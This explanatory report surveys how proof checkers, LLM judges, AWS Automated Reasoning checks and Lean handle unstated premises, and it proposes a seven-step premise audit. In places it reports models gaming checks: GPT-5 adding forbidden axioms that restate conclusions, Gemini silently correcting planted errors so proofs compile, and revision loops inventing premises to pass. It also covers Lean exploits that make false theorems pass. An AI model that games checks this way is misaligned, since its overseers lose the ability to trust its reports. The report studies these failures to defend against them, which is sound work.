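GPT-5 often completed its proofs by adding axioms in the second stage, despite the instruction not to. Kim and colleagues found 107 such cases in 909 attempts by comparing the code from the two stages. They set aside two that came from faulty problems and had the judge classify the other 105:

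| What the added axiom does | Cases |
|---|---|
| Restates the conclusion | 59 |
| States common knowledge that is not in the premises | 17 |
| States something with no basis in the premises or common sense | 13 |
| Contradicts the other axioms | 12 |
| Contains another kind of error | 2 |
| Is acceptable | 2 |

A solver could in principle have caught the 59 restated conclusions and the 12 contradictions, about two thirds of the total. The 30 cases of common knowledge or invention are harder to catch because someone has to check whether the claim is true and whether the problem allows it.

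GPT-5 tended to add axioms after other attempts had failed. For 73 problems, it added an axiom in some runs but not in others. The runs with an added axiom averaged 2.06 rounds of the second stage, compared with 1.31 for the runs without one.

GPT-5 gave 90 definite answers to "uncertain" FOLIO problems but added axioms in only 73 FOLIO attempts, so at least 17 of these wrong answers must have another cause, such as an error in the first stage.

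The comparison between one pass and two stages is also uneven. With two stages, Kim and colleagues could detect an added axiom by comparing two versions of the code, whatever the final answer. One pass produces only one version, so they relied mainly on wrong answers and on problems proved both ways. Both tests could miss an added premise that led to a right answer. The researchers acknowledge that some unfaithfulness may have gone undetected, and they tested only two models.

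### Mistranslations that are harder to detect

DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked axioms in only two attempts, yet it gave 111 wrong definite answers in the two-stage condition. Some of these reflect ambiguous or faulty problems, but Kim and colleagues trace its errors to the first stage. If the model mistranslates a premise there, the second stage doesn't need to add anything, so comparing the two versions of the axioms shows no difference.

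One FOLIO problem shows how the two models handled the same gap. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympic games. The argument needs a premise connecting Tokyo to those games.

GPT-5 translated the premise as a claim about a place and the conclusion as a claim about an event. It could not connect them, so it added the conclusion as an axiom in the second stage. It still answered "uncertain", apparently because it treated the axiom as illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its answer, "true", was correct.

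DeepSeek-R1's version contains the missing premise, but no formula states it. A reader checking GPT-5's axioms would see one that the text does not support, while DeepSeek-R1's look like a translation of the text. To find the problem, a reader has to compare each formula with the English sentence, and the LLM judge missed it. In another problem, the judge missed that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six errors it had overlooked and some false alarms.

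*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) explains that a solver's verdict cannot distinguish a correct translation from a wrong one that leads to the same verdict, because any score that depends only on the verdict must be the same for both. For example, translating "payable within at most 30 days" as "at least 30 days" reverses the meaning, but a solver reports that each formula can be true.

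They compared other ways of telling correct translations from wrong ones, using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Comparing five attempts at translation scored 0.863. Translating the formulas back into English and comparing the texts scored only 0.578, on a somewhat different set. A model trained to judge translations scored 0.961. Its training labels came from using Z3 to test whether each translation was equivalent to a reference formalization. The trained model does not need a reference in use, but its judgments of faithfulness depend on the references used to label its training data.

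### Judges that overlook gaps

An LLM judge can fill a gap without writing anything down, as when it passes the invoice step by assuming the customary 30 days.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested three judges on 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. They replaced one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible one that does not follow, and asked the judge whether the step followed from those before it. They also ran the test with the original step. In the last column of the table, the share of correct steps that pass is divided by the share of wrong steps that pass:

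| Judge | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Ratio of passes, correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 13.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 11.2 |

A pass from any of these judges is evidence that a step is correct. A pass from DeepSeek-V3.1 is the strongest evidence, but that judge also rejects almost a third of the correct steps. Mittal and Arike recommend o4-mini because it is the best overall at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. The judges did worse when they had to search a whole solution for an error, flagging 40% to 55% of error-free solutions.

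In a second experiment, Mittal and Arike deleted steps instead of replacing them, removing between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution. They asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. Even with 70% removed, the average rating stayed around 3. GPT-4.1, which had access to the deleted steps, gave lower reference ratings.

This result fits the idea that judges fill gaps but does not prove it. A judge may have worked out the missing steps, or may have rated the text as complete because it read smoothly. The reference ratings also come from a language model, and a random deletion sometimes removes a step that a competent reader would not need.

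A solver is stricter than an LLM judge because it can use only the premises it receives. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, compared LLM judges with a checker that translates each step into formulas and has a theorem prover test it against the premises the step cites. On individual steps, three LLM judges agreed with human experts 77% to 87% of the time, even with a reference solution. The solver-based checker agreed with the experts 98% to 99% of the time without one. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the solver accepts fewer fluent but invalid arguments. Agreement alone does not show this, since a judge can also disagree with experts by being too strict. The problems are also puzzles that state every necessary premise, so strictness does no harm there. In an ordinary document, the same checker would reject steps that rely on common knowledge.

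*QEDBENCH* (2026) compares human and LLM grading of university-level proofs and reports that the LLM judges are too lenient. Human graders deduct heavily for broken links in the argument and unstated constraints, whereas the LLM judges tend to give some credit to any proof that contains something mathematically coherent, even if it has no bearing on the problem. The LLM judges also rewarded proofs of impossible theorems.

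*Know Your Limits* finds the same tendency outside mathematics. When asked whether statements follow from the text of real contracts, language models frequently relied on assumptions that the contract did not support. Checking with a solver gave more cautious answers. The most accurate method was formal reasoning by the language model itself, so accuracy does not show that the contract supported the assumptions.

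### Why the rates differ

Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two most faithful formalizers in the test by Cornish and colleagues, but in the test by Gui and colleagues it changed about 95% of the altered numbers back to their original values. The tests used different datasets and different tasks. In the first, the model only had to write a statement, and Lean accepts a false statement if no proof is required. In the second, it had to write a proof that compiles, and Lean rejects a false line in a proof unless the model leaves a placeholder there. The model was also told not to make corrections in the first test and asked for code that compiles in the second.

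The same difference may explain GPT-5's results. The one-pass baseline prompt included an example that ends in "uncertain", while the second stage of the two-stage condition asked for a complete proof and its only example was a successful one. In *LeanSide*, too, many of the unfaithful corrections came from a loop that revised the code until it compiled. These results suggest that models repair errors mostly when their task is to produce something that passes. A checker that asks for supporting premises and retries after each failure gives its model such a task.

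This is still an inference from experiments that differ in several ways. Gui and colleagues suggest that prompts rewarding models for preserving errors might improve faithfulness, but they did not test any. The nudged version of Kim and colleagues' test comes closest to varying only the prompt, but it produced just 17 unfaithful errors.

Most of the planted errors also differ from the invoice step with a 60-day contract. "2 × 54 = 118" is false by arithmetic alone, so a formalizer has to distort the claim or assume something absurd to make it pass. A 30-day payment term, by contrast, is a reasonable assumption that is false for one customer. Testing whether a checker catches this kind of error would require steps that depend on a premise that is usually true but contradicted by the source document, and none of these experiments was designed around such steps.

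## How systems in use report unstated assumptions

The checkers in these experiments are mostly research prototypes. Tools that businesses and mathematicians already use also encounter unstated assumptions, and they generally report an assumption instead of adding it and passing the step. The user then decides whether to accept it.

### From a company's rules to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks. Companies use it to compare a chatbot's answers with their own rules on subjects such as refunds or parental leave. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes three stages:

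1. *Policy.* The customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. The tool extracts variables, such as an employee's months of service, and rules that connect them. It writes the rules in SMT-LIB, the notation that VeriCoT uses, and links each one to the sentences that support it, so that the customer can look for mistakes.
2. *Translation.* Several language models each translate a question and its answer into premises and claims. If a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave and the chatbot says yes, the premises are the full-time job and the 18 months, and the claim is that the employee is eligible.
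3. *Validation.* A solver tests the claims against the premises and the policy.

If too few of the models agree on a translation, the tool reports it as ambiguous. If the text does not fit the policy's variables, the finding is "no translations". Otherwise there are four possible findings. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, give the exact conditions, where M is the policy, P the premises and C the claim:

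| Finding | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impossible | M entails that P is false |
| Invalid | M and P entail that C is false |
| Valid | M and P entail C |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor its negation |

The tool tests the conditions in this order. "Valid", "invalid" and "satisfiable" correspond to the verdicts "entailed", "contradicted" and "neither".

### What "satisfiable" means

Suppose that a firm's policy has two rules:

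- An unpaid invoice that is older than its payment term is overdue.
- An unpaid invoice that is not older than its payment term is not overdue.

An employee asks whether an invoice is overdue after 38 days without payment, which is the time from 3 March to 10 April. The chatbot answers "Yes". The finding depends on what the question says about the payment term:

| Payment term in the question | Finding |
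|---|---|
| 30 days | Valid |
| 60 days | Invalid |
| Not stated | Satisfiable |
| Both 30 and 60 days | Impossible |

When the tool reports a "satisfiable" finding, it returns two scenarios, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Here the first might set the term to 30 days and the second to 60. AWS advises developers to compare the scenarios to find the missing condition. They can then ask the user about it, add it to the answer, or show the answer with a caveat.

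The two scenarios are only examples, so they show that the payment term matters but not that the answer changes between 37 and 38 days. The solver may also return nonsensical values, such as a term of minus 5 days, unless a rule excludes them.

In a harder case, the scenarios can reveal an assumption that most readers would miss. An and colleagues describe a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and the total is subject to 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. The calculation seems to confirm it:

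- The low-season fee is $37.50.
- The discount lowers it to $22.50, and the processing fee raises it to $32.50.
- With tax, the visit costs $35.75.

But the park also sells credits, each worth $1 toward admission, for $0.60. Using them cuts the discount to 25%, which makes the fee $38.13. A visitor who buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the other $23.13 in cash spends $35.34 with tax, which is within the budget. The chatbot's answer therefore assumes that the visitor uses no credits. The tool returned "satisfiable", with one scenario for each case. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the answer as valid.

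A "satisfiable" result can mean that the policy is missing a rule, rather than that the question is missing a condition. If the invoice policy lacked its second rule, a 60-day term would give "satisfiable" instead of "invalid", because no rule would define when an invoice is *not* overdue. Similarly, AWS's example rule for parental leave makes full-time employees eligible after 12 months but does not exclude anyone else. Without a further rule, the answer "Yes" would be "satisfiable" for someone with six months of service.

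"Valid" also applies only to what the tool could translate. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a claim that a student may hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. That claim may count as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Similarly, a policy might have no variable for a supplier's promise to wait until May. The tool lists the parts that it recognized as relevant but could not translate, and a developer has to read that list.

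### When the answer is revised until it passes

The tool returns findings but does not block answers, and the developer's application handles the findings. For example, the application can send them to a language model to rewrite the answer, then check the new answer. An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, and the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds, mainly because "satisfiable" answers became valid.

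The model can make the invoice answer valid in two ways. It can write "It is overdue if the payment term is 37 days or less", which is true. It can also write "The payment term is 30 days, so it is overdue". According to AWS's documentation, premises can come from the answer as well as the question, so the tool could accept the 30 days as a premise and return "valid". If the contract gives 60 days, that repair would be false, but the pass rate would count it the same as the conditional answer.

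The evaluation's test set included 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the source text. After up to ten rounds of revision, the tool passed an answer to one of them. A panel of three LLM judges passed answers to nine, and three other methods passed answers to all 14. The tool's result is encouraging, but 14 questions are too few to estimate how often revision invents a premise.

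### Amazon's accuracy figures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. The closest result in the paper by An and colleagues is 99.4%, but that figure measures what they call soundness, which is not accuracy in the usual sense. (It is also different from the soundness of an argument.) They define it as

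soundness = 1 − (number of wrong approvals / number of all decisions)

They tested the tool on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each, which makes 1,689 decisions. Of these, 1,131 concerned valid answers and 558 concerned answers that were wrong, incomplete or untranslatable. The tool approved 169 of the valid answers and 10 of the others, which gives these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
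|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| Valid answers approved | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |
| Other answers approved | 10/558 | 1.8% |
| Accuracy | (169 + 548)/1,689 | 42.4% |

A program that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining, and argue that a wrong approval in finance or health care does more harm than sending a good answer to a person for review.

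The tool's approval is still good evidence that an answer is valid, since the tool approved valid answers about eight times as often as other answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, acting as a judge, approved 55% of the valid answers, and its ratio was about six. The difference between the ratios is uncertain because the tool made only 10 wrong approvals.

An and colleagues made 56 of the test items by deleting a necessary condition from a correct answer, but their main results group these with the other invalid items. They also note that such mechanical changes may not resemble the mistakes that language models make in practice.

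Nobody had corrected the policies in this test by hand. In a separate case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 to 20 of 44 and lowered wrong approvals from 2 of 18 to none. However, the people correcting the policy had used some of the test items.

Most of the paper's authors work for AWS, and the test set is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. No independent evaluation appears to have been published. The documentation is good evidence of what the tool is designed to return, but not of how often a developer or customer reads the two scenarios and accepts the wrong one.

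### Lean's list of axioms

Lean, the proof assistant in several of the experiments with planted errors, allows users to declare axioms, which are statements that it accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier results. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to read the list:

- `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are standard parts of Lean's logic and harmless.
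- `sorryAx` means that the proof, or something it relies on, is incomplete. Users write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean treats it as an axiom that can prove anything.
- Any other axiom is an extra assumption, and the theorem can be trusted only as far as that axiom can.

The list is necessary because Lean's editor shows check marks even if an earlier result contains `sorry`. If someone declares "the payment term is 30 days" as an axiom and uses it to prove that the invoice was overdue, the list will name that axiom. It would also name the axioms that GPT-5 added to finish its proofs in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but a reader would have to tell them apart from the axioms that state the problem.

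Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny Lean file that appears to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The file exploits a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. When the extraction starts at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. The editor showed its check marks, but the list of axioms included a fourth, which Lean adds when a proof relies on compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

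The list of axioms does not include assumptions written into the theorem itself. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), Lean user Yakov Pechersky proved 3 = 4 from the hypothesis 1 = 2, and Lean reported no axioms. This is correct, because the theorem claims only that *if* 1 = 2, then 3 = 4, but a reader who saw only the conclusion and the empty list would be misled. Similarly, a proof that an invoice was overdue could assume a 30-day payment term in a hypothesis, or set it in a definition, without adding anything to the list.

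### Checks for contradictory assumptions

A vacuity check tests whether a set of assumptions can all be true at once. Amazon's "impossible" finding is one example.

The check has to include the facts of the case, as an example from the Ryanair study shows. The policy contained these two rules:

- If a flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger gets no refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger gets a refund.

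The rules contradict each other only if a passenger is denied boarding on a flight that operates, so a test of the rules alone would find nothing wrong. The contradiction appeared only when a question described such a passenger. The tool then returned "impossible" along with both rules, which showed that the first rule needed an exception.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model translates written instructions for AI agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. Cedar's tools flag vacuous policies and conflicting rules, and the model gets up to three more attempts to fix the reported errors. The model could resolve a conflict by weakening the wrong rule, so rules that pass the checks may still not match the instructions.

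Vacuity checks and axiom lists catch different problems:

| Assumption | In the axiom list? | Does a vacuity check warn? |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom: the payment term is 30 days | Yes | No |
| Hypothesis: 1 = 2 | No | Yes |
| Hypothesis: the payment term is 30 days | No | No |

### Comparing the statement with what the user wanted

To catch a plausible extra hypothesis, someone has to compare the theorem with the claim the user wanted to prove. Lean's guide recommends a program called comparator for high-risk cases. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem. A proof with an added 30-day hypothesis would fail this check unless the user's file contained the same hypothesis.

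Comparator has limits too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports a bug in the kernel, the core program that checks every proof. The bug let a malicious file make the kernel accept any theorem, even under comparator. Developers released a fix in July. A similar tool, Axiom's *verify proof*, lets users exempt helper results that they have not yet proved, and then ignores errors and forbidden axioms inside those results.

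A program cannot compare a user's claim with the theorem symbol by symbol if the claim exists only in English. *claimcheck* (2026) uses two calls to a language model. The first translates the formal statement into English without seeing the original requirement, and the second compares the two English texts. On statements in Lean and three other formal languages, this raised macro recall (the share of each category classified correctly, averaged across categories) by 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points over a judge that compared the formal statement directly with the requirement. Letting the translating model see the requirement lowered the score by up to 3.0 points, perhaps because the model then read the requirement into the formula. Singh and colleagues had found that translating back into English was barely better than guessing, but they tested it on different material, so the results do not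 necessarily conflict.

### What mathematicians ask of authors

Language models now write proofs of open mathematical problems, and mathematicians are debating what authors should publish with them. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026) has more than 2,600 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It asks authors to disclose their tools, take full responsibility for correctness, and provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". It also warns that the difficulty with formal proofs is translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one.

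Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argued in August that this is not enough. He asks authors who report proofs by language models for three things:

- *An explanation written by a person.* Referees of a recent set of test problems had found that the models explained routine steps at length but passed quickly over the new and interesting ones.
- *A formalization*, so that a program can check the proof.
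- *The prompts, the model's exact version and any software that guided it.* For a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks, OpenAI published the full prompt and a Lean version in July but did not identify the model.

Boldt expects the objection that other mathematicians do not face such demands. He replies that these authors do much less of the work and that referees need protection from large numbers of poor papers. This is one mathematician's proposal, not an agreed standard.

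Boldt also warns that a formal statement may not match the informal one. But neither he nor the declaration asks authors to publish the list of axioms their proof depends on, although one Lean command produces it.

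## How to audit a proposed premise

A list of axioms shows what a proof assumes, but the reader still has to decide whether to accept each one. Seven checks can help the reader judge a premise that a checker has proposed. A solver can do the first four and part of the fifth. The rest need documents, language models or people, so they come after the solver has removed the useless candidates. Researchers have measured some of these checks separately, but nobody appears to have tested them as a sequence.

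| Check | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The premises are consistent without the conclusion | One solver query | Measured on logic problems |
| 2. The premise neither restates the conclusion nor merely links the stated premises to it | Two queries | Argued, though experiments show that the fault is common |
| 3. The step fails without the premise | One query per added premise | Argued |
| 4. The premise does not also support a corrupted step | One query per corrupted version | Argued |
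| 5. Someone has looked for rival premises | A query, a model call and a search | One related experiment |
| 6. A source or an independent factual check supports the premise | A search, sometimes a person's time | Measured in part |
| 7. The judge did not propose the premise and does not know the wanted verdict | A separate model call or a second person | Indirect |

As before, P stands for the stated premises and C for the step's conclusion. A is the proposed premise.

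### Consistency without the conclusion

The checker uses the solver to test whether P and A can all be true together. It leaves C out so that any contradiction must come from the premises. If the premises contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, so the proof is worthless.

Canoğlu and Qara's results indicate how much this query can catch. Their pipeline changed 378 answers from "uncertain" to "true" or "false", and 52 of the new answers were wrong. In 41 of those 52 cases, the formulas for the premises contradicted one another. The prover tries to prove a statement before its negation, so it answered "true" in all 41. Another 28 answers rested on contradictory premises and were right only because the correct answer happened to be "true".

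Most of these contradictions came from translation. One puzzle has the rule that everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. In the puzzle's generator, "either ... or" means one or the other but not both. Michelle does both, so the rule does not apply to her, and another premise states that she cannot express herself. The translation dropped "but not both", so the rule applied to her and the premises contradicted each other.

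If the pipeline had rejected proofs from contradictory premises, 96.4% of the answers it changed on ProverQA, the hardest set, would have been right, instead of 78.4%. Its accuracy there would have fallen by 1.5 points, because 27 of those proofs had led to the right answer by luck. A benchmark counts such answers as correct, but a checker has to establish whether the step follows, so it should reject these proofs despite the lower accuracy.

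The consistency query has to cover all the added premises at once. Payment terms of 14 and 30 days are each consistent with what the invoice step states, but together they are contradictory, and anything would follow from them. Feng and colleagues test the joined premises in their outline of VeriCoT, but in their detailed description they test each candidate separately and then join those that pass, which would let such a pair through.

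A single 30-day term passes this check unless the contract is already part of P.

### When a claim and its negation both fail

A checker can detect inconsistent premises with two queries that it should run anyway. One tests whether the premises can be true together with a claim, and the other tests whether they can be true together with the claim's negation. If the solver refutes both, the premises are inconsistent.

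Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to write formulas, run Z3 and revise their work over several turns. One of their examples is a FOLIO problem about animals near a campus. The premises make Rockie a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The correct answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out that a rabbit is also a turtle. The smallest trained model went through these steps:

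1. It tested the claim and its negation, and both were possible. This already meant "uncertain", but the model carried on.
2. It added axioms that made the kinds of animal mutually exclusive. One of the two queries now failed, which seemed to settle the question.
3. It ran both queries with the new axioms, and both failed.
4. It tested the premises and axioms without the claim and found a contradiction.
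5. It removed the axioms, got the original result again and answered "uncertain". It explained that the premises do not state that rabbits and turtles are separate categories.

Before training, the same model had added similar axioms and answered "false".

The axioms that the trained model withdrew are true of real animals, so they would have passed a factual check. The model withdrew them because they conflicted with the puzzle. In a contract review, a conflict between an ordinary fact and the stated premises might mean that a stated premise is wrong, and a checker that always withdraws its own additions would miss the error.

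To find the source of a contradiction, the checker can drop A and rerun the test. If the contradiction disappears, A conflicts with the stated premises. If it remains, the stated premises or their translations conflict with one another. Ganguly and colleagues give another example, of the second kind, in which 12 facts and 12 rules cannot all be true. The trained model identified the contradiction.

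The logic of the test is certain, but the only evidence that models act on it is these two examples. Training raised the smallest model's accuracy per attempt from 85.6% to 97.0% and cut its solver calls from 4.1 to 2.5 per attempt, but those gains reflect everything the model learned, not just this test.

### Restatements and bare links

Two queries detect premises that assume what they should support:

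- Does A entail C by itself? If so, A restates the conclusion or claims even more.
- Does the conditional "if P then C" entail A? Any A that repairs the step entails this conditional, so if the conditional also entails A, the two are equivalent and A adds nothing except the link.

The checker must run both queries without assuming P. P includes the rule that an invoice is overdue only after its term has run out, so given P, "the payment term is at most 37 days" and "the invoice was overdue on 10 April" are equivalent. A test that assumed P would therefore reject the most useful premise as circular.

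A premise that restates the conclusion can be acceptable if it has a source. For example, if the supplier's statement of account lists an invoice as overdue, the conclusion that it is overdue comes directly from that document, and the checker should cite it. Without such a source, the restatement has no support.

More than half of the added axioms that Kim and colleagues classified restated the conclusion. One formalizer that Cornish and colleagues tested took the false equation it was translating and added it as a hypothesis. The two queries would catch such cases if the translation is correct. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) describes an audit that checks an AI agent's reasoning for six kinds of fault before the agent acts on it. A solver can check for faults such as circular reasoning and contradiction once the step is written as formulas. Others, such as missing assumptions and overgeneralization,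 need judgment.

Both queries can miss a link that is written as a general rule. For example, "Every invoice unpaid on 10 April was overdue" does not entail C by itself, because this invoice might have been paid, and it is not equivalent to the conditional. But it is still little more than the conclusion in a general form.

### Dropping and weakening the premise

The checker removes each added premise in turn and tests the step again. If the step still follows, the premise was unnecessary. For "the payment term is 30 days and the customer is based in Leeds", this removes the customer's location. VeriCoT's judge rated about a fifth of its common-sense premises unnecessary, so the check should find premises to remove, although Feng and colleagues did not test it.

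Which premises remain can depend on the order in which the checker tries to remove them. Suppose it has added "the term is 30 days" and "this supplier treats all invoices as overdue after five weeks". Either is enough on its own, so the checker will drop whichever it tries to remove first. It should keep the one that is easier to look up.

A premise can be necessary and still claim more than the step needs. When the premise sets a numerical limit, the solver can find the weakest version that works by repeatedly halving the interval between a value that works and one that fails. For example, if a maximum term of 30 days works and one of 60 days fails, the solver tries 45 (fails), 37 (works), 41 (fails), 39 (fails) and 38 (fails). After these five queries, the premise is "the term is at most 37 days". Later checks should use this weaker premise.

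### Corrupting the step

In this check, the auditor changes the step so that it is plainly wrong and tests whether A still supports it. For example, nobody would expect an invoice dated 9 April to be overdue on 10 April. That conclusion does not follow from "The term is at most 37 days" or "The term is 30 days", but it does follow from "Every invoice unpaid on 10 April was overdue", which applies whatever the invoice's date. The check therefore catches this general rule, which the queries for restatements missed.

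The corrupted version has to be wrong whatever premise fills the gap. Changing 10 April to 5 April doesn't work, because with a 30-day term the invoice was already overdue on 5 April. The check also misses premises that are specific but false. A 30-day term gives sensible results for every date, even if the contract sets 60 days.

If P and A are consistent and entail C, they cannot also entail "not C", so testing A against the opposite conclusion adds nothing at this point. But the checker might propose an equally plausible premise that, together with P, entails "not C", so it has to look for one.

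### Rival premises

The solver can start the search by producing a situation in which P is true and C is false, such as one with a 60-day term. The negation of the weakened premise is "the term is at least 38 days", which covers every rival about the payment term, so the auditor can check the contract for a term that long.

Other rivals involve facts that the formulas do not mention. The supplier might have agreed to wait until May, or the customer might have paid on 1 April and the ledger might be out of date. A model asked only for support is unlikely to raise these. In a separate call that omits the proposed premise, the auditor can ask under what circumstances the step would fail. The auditor then runs the answers through the same solver checks and includes any rival that nobody can rule out in the report on the step.

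The closest test of searching for rival premises is Dillig and colleagues' experiment, in which programmers judged warnings better with a tool that looked for facts on both sides. The tool also made the questions narrow and easy to answer, so the experiment does not show how much the search for rivals contributed. A search will also miss any rival that neither the model nor the auditor thinks of.

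### Tracing the premise to a source

Some premises that seem to be missing already follow from the given material. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that write formal proofs. When an agent reports that it cannot finish because a fact is missing, the system tries to prove that fact from the material already given. If it succeeds, it rejects the report and the proof attempt continues. Similarly, the system accepts a report that a statement is false only with a proof of the negation or a concrete counterexample. Otherwise the report remains "unverified".

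If the premise does not follow, someone has to find a source passage that entails it. Suppose the premise is that an invoice was overdue on 10 April. The contract reads "payable within 30 days of receipt", and the customer received the invoice on 12 March, so payment was not due until 11 April. A hasty reader who searched for "30 days" would find the passage and take it as confirmation.

Premises with no source document need the most care. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examines how language models explain whether code has security flaws. In one case, Sonnet 5 judged a piece of operating-system code safe because a function "is always called with a valid seqf", which it called "an accepted kernel convention". Readers can easily mistake such a claim for a fact about the code when it appears in running text. The paper's method puts assumptions about conventions and about the behavior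 of other functions into separate fields, where a judge can verify or reject each one.

If a proposed premise is common knowledge, a model's judgment that it is generally true can replace a source, but a premise about the terms of a particular contract still needs one. OpenIKLR was less accurate without a model checking whether premises were generally true.

### Who judges

A separate judge is usually brought in to avoid self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. The evidence for this bias is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 8 of 20 models favored their own output, 9 rated it too low and 3 showed almost no bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that earlier measurements confused bias with quality, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's. *Self-Preference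 Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that the bias is clearest when models score free text. Rating the plausibility of a premise is a similar task.

Shared assumptions are a stronger reason, but switching models may not be enough, because another model with similar training data will probably also rate 30 days as plausible. A judge that reads the contract can use evidence the first model did not.

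The audit should also hide from the judge which answer would make the step pass. VeriCoT gives its judge the step that the premise is meant to support. OpenIKLR withholds the step, but it also withholds the case, so its judge cannot detect an exception. A compromise is to give the judge the documents and an open question, such as "When is payment of this invoice due?" The solver then compares the answer with 10 April. The *claimcheck* results also support hiding the wanted answer, since its translating model did slightly worse when given the original requirement.

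### Reporting "valid given A"

After the audit, the step should not simply be marked as passed, because the verdict depends on the premise:

| What the auditor finds | Report on the invoice step |
|---|---|
| The contract gives 30 days from the invoice date | Valid given A1: the term is at most 37 days. Source: the contract |
| The contract gives 60 days | Contradicted by the contract |
| Nobody can find the contract | Valid given A1, unconfirmed. Fails if the term is 38 days or longer |

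A chain of reasoning needs one running list of such assumptions. Each entry should give the assumption's exact wording, source and status, and the steps that rely on it. A step that cites earlier steps also relies on their assumptions.

Without this inheritance, a checker can accept steps that depend on rejected ones, as Canoğlu and Qara's did. In one problem, a model reasoned that the restaurant chain Subway does not receive many negative reviews. The prover rejected two steps because no premise states that Subway is a restaurant. It then accepted three later steps that depended on the rejected ones, because each followed from the statements it cited. On FOLIO, 12.8% of accepted steps cited a rejected one. With a running list, "Subway is a restaurant" would be A1, and the final conclusion would be marked "valid given A1".

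The list also lets the auditor withdraw an assumption. Suppose the auditor accepts the invoice step given A1. The chain then calculates a late fee, but later cites a letter that gives the customer until 2 May to pay, which conflicts with A1. The auditor can withdraw A1 and recheck the invoice step and the fee, but not the steps that didn't use A1.

*Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) proposes starting the list earlier. The model first lists the information needed to answer the question and labels each item as given, inferred or missing. A validator then checks the items. The model should be less likely to invent support for a conclusion it hasn't written yet. But the first list may omit assumptions that later steps use, so it still needs additions as the chain grows.

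### How doubt accumulates

If a conclusion relies on several premises, all of them must be true for the argument to be sound. If the premises are independent, the probability that all are true is the product of their individual probabilities. For five premises at 0.9 each, that is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The conclusion may still be true if a premise is false, so the argument supports a probability of at least about 0.59 for the conclusion.

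Premises are often not independent. Without any assumption about how they are related, the probability that all are true has two limits:

- It cannot exceed the probability of the least certain premise, here 0.9.
- It cannot fall below 1 minus the sum of the doubts, here 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The upper limit applies if the five premises are either all true or all false, for example because they all come from the same scanned contract. The lower limit applies if at most one of them can be false at a time.

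A second judge helps less when the two judges tend to make the same errors. If each accepts a false premise 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will accept it 1% of the time. If they share a mistaken assumption, both may accept it 10% of the time, in which case the second judge catches nothing the first missed.

The product also shows which premises are most worth checking. Four premises at 0.99 and one at 0.6 give a product of about 0.58. Confirming the weak one raises this to 0.96, while confirming one of the others barely changes it. A premise that supports several steps counts only once, and without a list it is easy to count it again.

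All of this requires calibrated probabilities. A judge's stated confidence is not enough, because a judge that reports 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time.

### Calibrating the auditor with planted errors

To learn how often an audit goes wrong, an experimenter can give it premises whose truth is already known:

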